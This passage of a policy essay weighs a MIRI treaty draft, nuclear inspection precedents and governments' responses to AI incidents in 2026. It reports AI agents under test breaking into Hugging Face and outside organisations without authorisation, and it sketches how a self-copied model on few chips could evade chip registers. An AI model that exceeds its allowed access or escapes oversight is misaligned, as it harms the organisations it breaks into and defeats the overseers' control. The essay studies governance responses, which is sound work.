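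MIRI's draft is mainly concerned with loss of control over an AI system, and its articles on registers, inspection and enforcement would all be relevant in that crisis. Inspectors could order a data centre to switch off any hardware they could not check, and with the right devices could disable chips remotely. But these powers depend on knowing where the chips are. Under the draft's schedule, governments find clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day, those above 100 by the hundredth, and the rest within two years. A system that had copied itself to a few dozen chips would have more than three months before anyone expected to find it, and one on fewer than 16 chips would be outside the register.

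The agreement also has no article on searching for a model that is already running, so it would suit a crisis set off by a bad scare better than one in which a model has actually escaped. Scher and colleagues accept that once a truly dangerous system exists, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, by more intrusive means, which is why they want to stop earlier. They also judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by themselves. If that stops being true, the agreement will have an important gap even if nobody has broken a rule.

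Some provisions would help in all three cases: a hotline, a duty to report serious accidents, a rehearsed plan for switching systems off, and inspectors whom the affected countries trusted. The drafters have given these much less attention than the training limits. MIRI's agreement obliges members to report illegal training runs but has no general duty to report an accident with a legal model. The 2023 treaty comes closer by requiring governments to share evidence about dangerous abilities, but that requirement is only a sentence long. After Chernobyl, governments needed a whole convention to settle what a state must report.

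These provisions would also be easiest to adopt separately, as Wilkinson and colleagues recommend. MIRI's main articles are harder to separate. The training limit needs the chip register, the register is of little use without checks on what the chips do, and all three depend on the research ban. Ministers who adopted only the part that suited their crisis might achieve very little. The drafters have not worked out which combinations of articles would still be effective.

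### Where nuclear precedents help

Most of the precedents in the MIRI draft come from arms control, especially nuclear treaties. The draft presents them as evidence of what governments have been able to do, not of what would work for AI.

The nuclear record is useful for deciding how to organise an AI agency. Negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspection to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA, so inspectors could change their methods without reopening the treaty. Scher and colleagues say that a real AI agreement might likewise leave out the figures in their draft. The IAEA also shows that one agency can monitor hundreds of sites at once. It inspects more than 700 declared facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals on equipment and material. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors weighed or x-rayed vehicles leaving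 each other's former missile factories without entering the factories. Inspectors could also learn something about a data centre from outside by measuring its power use and heat, though Scher and colleagues think inspectors would also need to go inside.

Uranium and chips are alike in one respect, since the supply of both passes through a few chokepoints. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Unlike the Atomic Development Authority, an AI agency could leave ownership in private hands and track the chips from the factory.

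The Non-Proliferation Treaty also offers a lesson about exit clauses. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave, reversed its decision, and then left in 2003. Several governments still don't recognise the withdrawal, but North Korea has nuclear weapons. MIRI's clause requiring members to surrender chips before leaving responds to that history. It would be hard to enforce against a large country, but other members would at least know in advance what a refusal means.

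### Where they mislead

The nuclear analogy is most misleading about fixed limits. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, and Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for a cap on AI training. But a kiloton is still the same amount of energy, and the IAEA has been able to use eight kilograms of plutonium for decades as roughly the amount needed for one bomb. If that amount fell as fast as the computation needed to train a given AI model, it would drop below one kilogram within two years. Inspectors would then have to look for smaller and smaller amounts in more and more places.

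Nuclear inspectors can also learn a good deal from enriched uranium, which leaves traces of what a plant has done. Chips leave no such evidence, and the same chips can train a forbidden model one day and run a permitted one the next. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did, so inspectors could limit training by requiring slow cables. A new training method could remove that difference, and the drafters recognise this by banning research into training spread over many small sites.

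An AI agency might also have to meet a stricter standard than nuclear agencies have. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is regarded as a success even though India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside it and acquired nuclear weapons. If the MIRI drafters are right about superintelligence, one exception would be enough to defeat their agreement. They say this themselves, which is why they add attacks on data centres to the usual inspections. The record of nuclear inspection is therefore weak support for their plan, because inspectors have never had to prevent every breach. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller could accept a few breaches and would find the nuclear record more encouraging.

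Nuclear inspectors acquired their powers slowly. The IAEA began work in 1957 with authority mainly over materials that governments declared. In 1997, after the 1991 Gulf War had exposed a secret Iraqi weapons programme, its board approved a model agreement that gave inspectors wider access to look for undeclared material. MIRI's agreement would need the equivalent for AI chips within 120 days. Governments might grant it that quickly after a severe enough scare, but in the nuclear case they waited until a country had nearly succeeded in cheating.

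## What the AI incidents of 2026 show so far

The AI incidents of 2026 are a fairer test of preparation than Bretton Woods or the bank rescue of 2008, because nobody knows yet which plans governments will use. Researchers had published their treaty drafts, and Wilkinson and colleagues their conditions for a productive crisis, before the shock came. By early December, less than five months had passed since the shock.

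In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured tests. Nobody had authorised any of this access. More incidents followed, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* describes agents that tried, sometimes successfully, to hack companies and governments. There were few known victims, but AI systems had done things that officials had previously discussed mostly as hypothetical.

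### The industry's own regulator

The US government set out its position before most of the diplomacy began. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 September that Washington would press the other G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. The group's leaders were due to meet in Miami in December.

On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies were modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers.

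Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, had already proposed an American standards body for AI in July, naming FINRA as an example. Prothom Alo, a Bangladeshi newspaper relaying a report by The Information, says the three companies want their new body to turn their safety promises into testable standards. It could start work at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The companies had approached two former White House officials about running it, but had not decided whether it would test models itself. People involved in the plan doubted that the US government's own testing centre had the skills and money to examine the most advanced models.

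Friedman's remark about ideas lying around fits this case well. An insider published a short proposal, and within about two months three companies had taken it up. But they seem to have borrowed only part of the FINRA model. American law requires most brokers to join FINRA, and a government commission supervises it, whereas the AI body would work outside government control. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had first wanted federal oversight.

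### The leaders' call and the American refusal

On 21 September, 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint statement led by Norway and Finland. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an international institution", which would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems crossed capability thresholds.

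The last request would please people who want either a new agency or stronger existing bodies, which may be why so many leaders could sign the statement. The statement does not name the UN's scientific panel or the network of national institutes. Hindustan Times points out that it also leaves the thresholds for governments to negotiate.

Thresholds that bring states together resemble the red lines of Wilkinson and colleagues. They also resemble a short proposal from May 2023, in which Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, with power to inspect systems and require audits above a certain level of capability or computing power. The leaders may have taken the idea from either source, from officials who had read both, or from nuclear history. No public evidence shows which, and no signatory has said that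 it worked from a treaty draft.

The leaders of the largest AI powers did not sign the call. The missing countries included the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The next day, in his speech to the UN General Assembly, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, 2026, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*). In the same debate, Guterres asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight.

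On 23 September the UN Security Council heard from Altman, from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and from Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which the agents had attacked. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that they called for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. The Council can bind every UN member, and it did so seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But the United States and China can each veto its resolutions, and there is no sign that any member proposed one on AI agents.

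Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, one of the best-known groups campaigning for limits on AI. He responded to the speeches by asking each country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and exclude companies that could not meet basic safety requirements. While leaders were discussing a new institution, he was asking for domestic laws that governments could start on at once.

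### What Washington was willing to sign

The United States did act, but in ways it could reverse. On 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping of China, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, Axios reported that month. The two sides planned another exchange by November. They have not published rules on what either must report, and it is unclear whether officials worked from an earlier design. The channel had a precedent in the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. MIRI had also suggested beginning with a joint declaration and some exchange of information, but two rival governments would probably begin that way without advice.

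On 29 September Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism (Reuters, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, published by CNA). The Brussels Times describes it as mainly self-regulation. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Listed companies already use all three to supervise their accounts, so the form probably came from ordinary corporate governance. The published AI treaty drafts do not seem to have contributed anything.

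The accord came quickly, eleven weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, because the president needed only six signatures and asked for nothing that Congress had to approve. The Treasury's first rescue programme in 2008 also began with a meeting of a few large companies, but the Treasury had $250 billion to offer them.

### The scientists' letter and a smaller first step

On 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems that are good at hacking and to keep a registry of serious security incidents, which should eventually become public. In the meantime, they wanted laboratories to keep such systems disconnected from outside networks and to accept independent oversight. They said voluntary commitments were not enough.

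The scientists wrote their proposal after the shock and fitted it closely to what had happened. The four treaty designs published earlier concentrate on how much computation developers may use, and none centres on how a laboratory should isolate a model during a test. The security audits in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty might have covered isolation, and a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would probably have kept companies from building the systems. But the drafts offered little to ministers who wanted to prevent a repeat of July's events without stopping AI development, and the scientists were able to write something more suitable in about three months. Their proposal only lists functions, however, and has no voting rules, budget or members.

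Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said a few days earlier that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. Neither denied that the incidents had happened.

Nine more countries had joined the leaders' call by the end of October. On 28 October Norway's prime minister and Finland's president held a virtual meeting on what to do next. According to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong of Singapore suggested that interested countries start with a pilot for sharing reports of failures and near misses. He took the idea from aviation, where investigators study near misses to prevent accidents, and hoped the pilot would build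 confidence "before moving towards a wider framework".

Five weeks after asking UN members to explore creating an institution, at least one signatory was recommending a trial that did not need one. People who want to build up working bodies will think this sensible, since the trial could show what a useful report contains. A sceptic could say that governments had already reduced their ambitions to what they could do without American consent. Both descriptions seem accurate.

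### November: Barbados and three coalitions

The UN and the government of Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November, where Guterres repeated his September proposal for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists what the framework would include: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot afford these things. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted member states to develop it within a year.

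Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* says the summit was looking for principles and methods that countries could adapt to their own systems. The summit was not meant to produce a treaty. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) says the approach did not assume one model for every country. The proposal's name resembles that of the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that an American standards agency published in 2023, but there is no evidence that one came from the other. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will decide how strongly to promote the proposal.

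The Barbados meeting also showed what smaller countries want from an agreement. According to UN figures quoted by Mediafax, high-income countries have about 500 teams for responding to AI incidents and low-income countries have six. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said her government should be able to cut off access to a foreign AI model in an emergency, and wanted this to be a condition of buying the model. Participants proposed shared regional pools of the chips that run AI. As in the pandemic talks, poorer countries want help and access as well as protection. None of the four treaty designs covers help or access in much detail.

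Three coalitions grew in the same weeks, including the one behind the Paris declaration on AI safety. When Canada announced its signature, the declaration had the backing of six governments and ten companies, but Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed. By the Barbados summit, Macron claimed the support of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. He argued that companies should have to accept the declaration's principles before selling in participating markets, which is close to what LaForge and Orr proposed.

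The United States was building its own coalition. On 15 November it and nine other countries signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains, according to *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026). The signatories included Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which had signed the leaders' call in September. An American official expected Germany, the Netherlands and the European Commission, which had also signed the call, to join the following week. The agreement sets up working groups and covers transport, energy and digital infrastructure, but does not limit what anyone may build.

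Britain leads the third. In September its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a global AI agreement, with Britain as an honest broker (Politico, relayed in Stanciuc (2026), *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he named it the Manchester Compact. According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), it would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks.

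Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of another Politico report, says Burnham modeled his plan on the G20 under Gordon Brown after the 2008 crisis and hopes for a deal in November 2027. The form of the agreement is undecided. Brown's G20 is an odd model for a coalition that may have to do without Washington. In 2009 the American government wanted the summit to succeed, and the Financial Stability Forum was ready to be enlarged. The British institute is an asset for Burnham, but the White House has told the G20 that it opposes new bodies.

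The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that King Charles presented a set of principles for AI at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, with executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attending. The drafters did not intend the principles to shape future regulation.

### What the responses drew on

| Response in 2026 | Existing body behind it | Earlier design |
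|---|---|---|
| Industry standards body, from 15 September | None | Hassabis's July proposal, with FINRA as the example |
| Leaders' call, 21 September | Asks UN members to build on what exists | No evidence |
| US–China dialogue, 25 September | None | No evidence; hotlines are an old precedent |
| White House accord, 29 September | None | No AI design known; resembles corporate auditing |
| Scientists' letter, 13 October | None | No evidence |
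| Incident-reporting pilot, 28 October | None yet | Aviation practice |
| Supply-chain declaration, 15 November | An existing American-led initiative | The initiative's own programme |
| Barbados appeal, 23 November | The UN | Guterres's proposal of 22 September |
| Manchester Compact, 30 November | The G20 | The G20's response to the 2008 crisis |

No response to the incidents is known to have used any of the treaty drafts. Politicians and companies that borrowed existing models took them from finance and aviation, which officials already understood. Governments have not started to negotiate a charter, so nobody has yet had a reason to look for articles on voting or withdrawal.

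The evidence is also biased toward this conclusion, because officials rarely say which papers they read, and a draft could have influenced a government's internal advice without appearing in any public text. Historians learned how White's plan shaped the debate in Washington from memoirs and archives that appeared decades later.

### The four conditions, checked before the outcome

Checking the events of 2026 against Wilkinson and colleagues' four conditions now, before anyone knows the outcome, avoids the risk of seeing the conditions as met just because things turned out well.

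**Symmetric harm.** The harm was not symmetric. The best-known victim was one company, and American laboratories had built and tested the systems that attacked it. There is no public evidence that the July incidents damaged China. However, the attacks did not come from a rival state, so Washington and Beijing had no reason to blame each other. Wilkinson and colleagues thought crises in which rivals blame each other were the least promising.

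Some of the necessary capacity already exists. Britain's institute has the skills, and the UN panel was able to comment within weeks, warning on 21 September that current safeguards were "unravelling". But the White House blocked the institute's early access to American models until 11 October, according to CNA. Because its work depends on another government's permission, the institute is in a weaker position than the central banks were in 2008.

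Agreement on the facts is stronger than usual, because the companies disclosed the incidents themselves and nobody of note disputes them. People disagree about what they mean. LeCun's view implies a need for better engineering, the scientists' letter calls for an international body, and Virkkunen's view relies on the law that Europe already has.

**Concentrated authority.** Trump had enough authority in Washington to get an accord in days, but no person or body has comparable authority internationally. The list also assumes that whoever holds the authority wants an agreement. In 2026 Trump had more influence over AI companies than anyone else, but he opposed international control, and his authority made it easier for him to provide a substitute for it.

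That is about one and a half of the four conditions. On the Chatham House account, the year should have produced voluntary measures and little durable international machinery, and so far it has. But on the simpler power-first view, American opposition alone would have led to the same result, so this year is little evidence that the four conditions are the right ones.

### What each position can claim

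Supporters of drafting first can say that a large group of leaders asked for an institution but had no agreed design for one. The call came about ten weeks after the break-in, and the follow-up meeting five weeks later discussed a pilot. If governments had already accepted a short text on reporting AI incidents, the signatories could have adopted it in September. This is a good argument for drafts that governments help to write, as Wilkinson and colleagues recommend, but a poor one for drafts by researchers, since those existed and no government is known to have taken one up. One year is a small sample, but it should lower estimates of how likely negotiators are to use an outsider's draft.

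People who favour building institutions can point out that much of the practical diplomacy concerned testing and incident reporting, which the national institutes had already begun working on. The British institute regained its access, and the UN panel gave leaders an independent body to cite. But they also expected a shock to bring new powers, and by early December no institute is known to have received the legal right to examine models. EconoTimes reports that Burnham's government plans legislation. A law obliging companies to submit their models would be the best evidence yet for their position.

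So far, the events of 2026 support the power-first view best. Critics usually object that historians infer what strong states wanted from what they got, but Washington stated its aim on 1 September, before the talks. It opposed new international bodies, and none exists. It accepted a voluntary accord, a bilateral dialogue and a supply-chain coalition of its own. The overlap between that coalition and the leaders' call also suggests that governments worried about American AI still want access to it.

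Some events fit the power-first view less well. The companies asked for more oversight than their government wanted, and the White House dropped its block on the British institute after a few weeks, though it is not clear why. Around thirty governments endorsed a call that the United States had refused to support. If they created an institution without the United States, and American companies then accepted its tests to sell in their markets, the power-first view would have to change.

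No government or agency has yet gained intrusive international powers, so the fear of a hurried founding remains unconfirmed. But the companies are the only participants with a working plan for a new body, candidates to run it and a start date. Critics of emergency rule-making warned that people with staff and access would have the most influence, and here the companies that need supervision are designing the body that would provide it.

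### Whether the window is open

There has not yet been an opportunity to create a binding AI agency with inspectors. The United States refuses it, there is no sign that China has offered to accept foreign inspectors, and governments are not discussing a text. The world did not miss its chance in 2026, because the strongest states were not willing to make the concessions that such an agency requires.

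Governments have an opportunity to set up the reporting and study of AI incidents, but they are moving slowly. After Chernobyl, they had a convention on reporting within five months. The same pace would have produced one on AI incidents by mid-December 2026, but the signatories of the leaders' call have only discussed a pilot. The IAEA's board ordered the drafts after Chernobyl, and nobody with equivalent authority did so for AI in 2026.

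If the shock of July makes governments willing to act for twelve months, as assumed earlier for the pandemic, that period will end in July 2027. Switzerland will hold the next AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June, about three weeks before then. The deal Burnham hopes for and Guterres's deadline for a framework both fall in November 2027, four months after the period ends. Another serious incident would start a new twelve-month period, and Burnham said in early December that cyberattacks had surged in recent weeks.

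The Geneva summit is therefore the most useful of these dates, but the Swiss government did not plan it as a negotiation. In August the government set aside nearly 6 million francs for it and chose Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to run it, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* reports that Switzerland is mainly inviting the ministers responsible for AI rather than heads of government, and that the minister in charge wants minimal regulation.

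Members of all six groups in the lower house of the Swiss parliament then asked for more money, verifiable results and a focus on the global risks of AI. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member, writes in Inside IT's *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* that the government now supports their motion. He wants countries to negotiate rules for the largest AI risks in Geneva, as they do for banks in Basel. The Basel Committee has no legal power, so he is asking for less than an agency. But the committee's members already supervised banks at home when they began writing common rules, and few of the ministers invited to Geneva have that kind of authority over an AI company.
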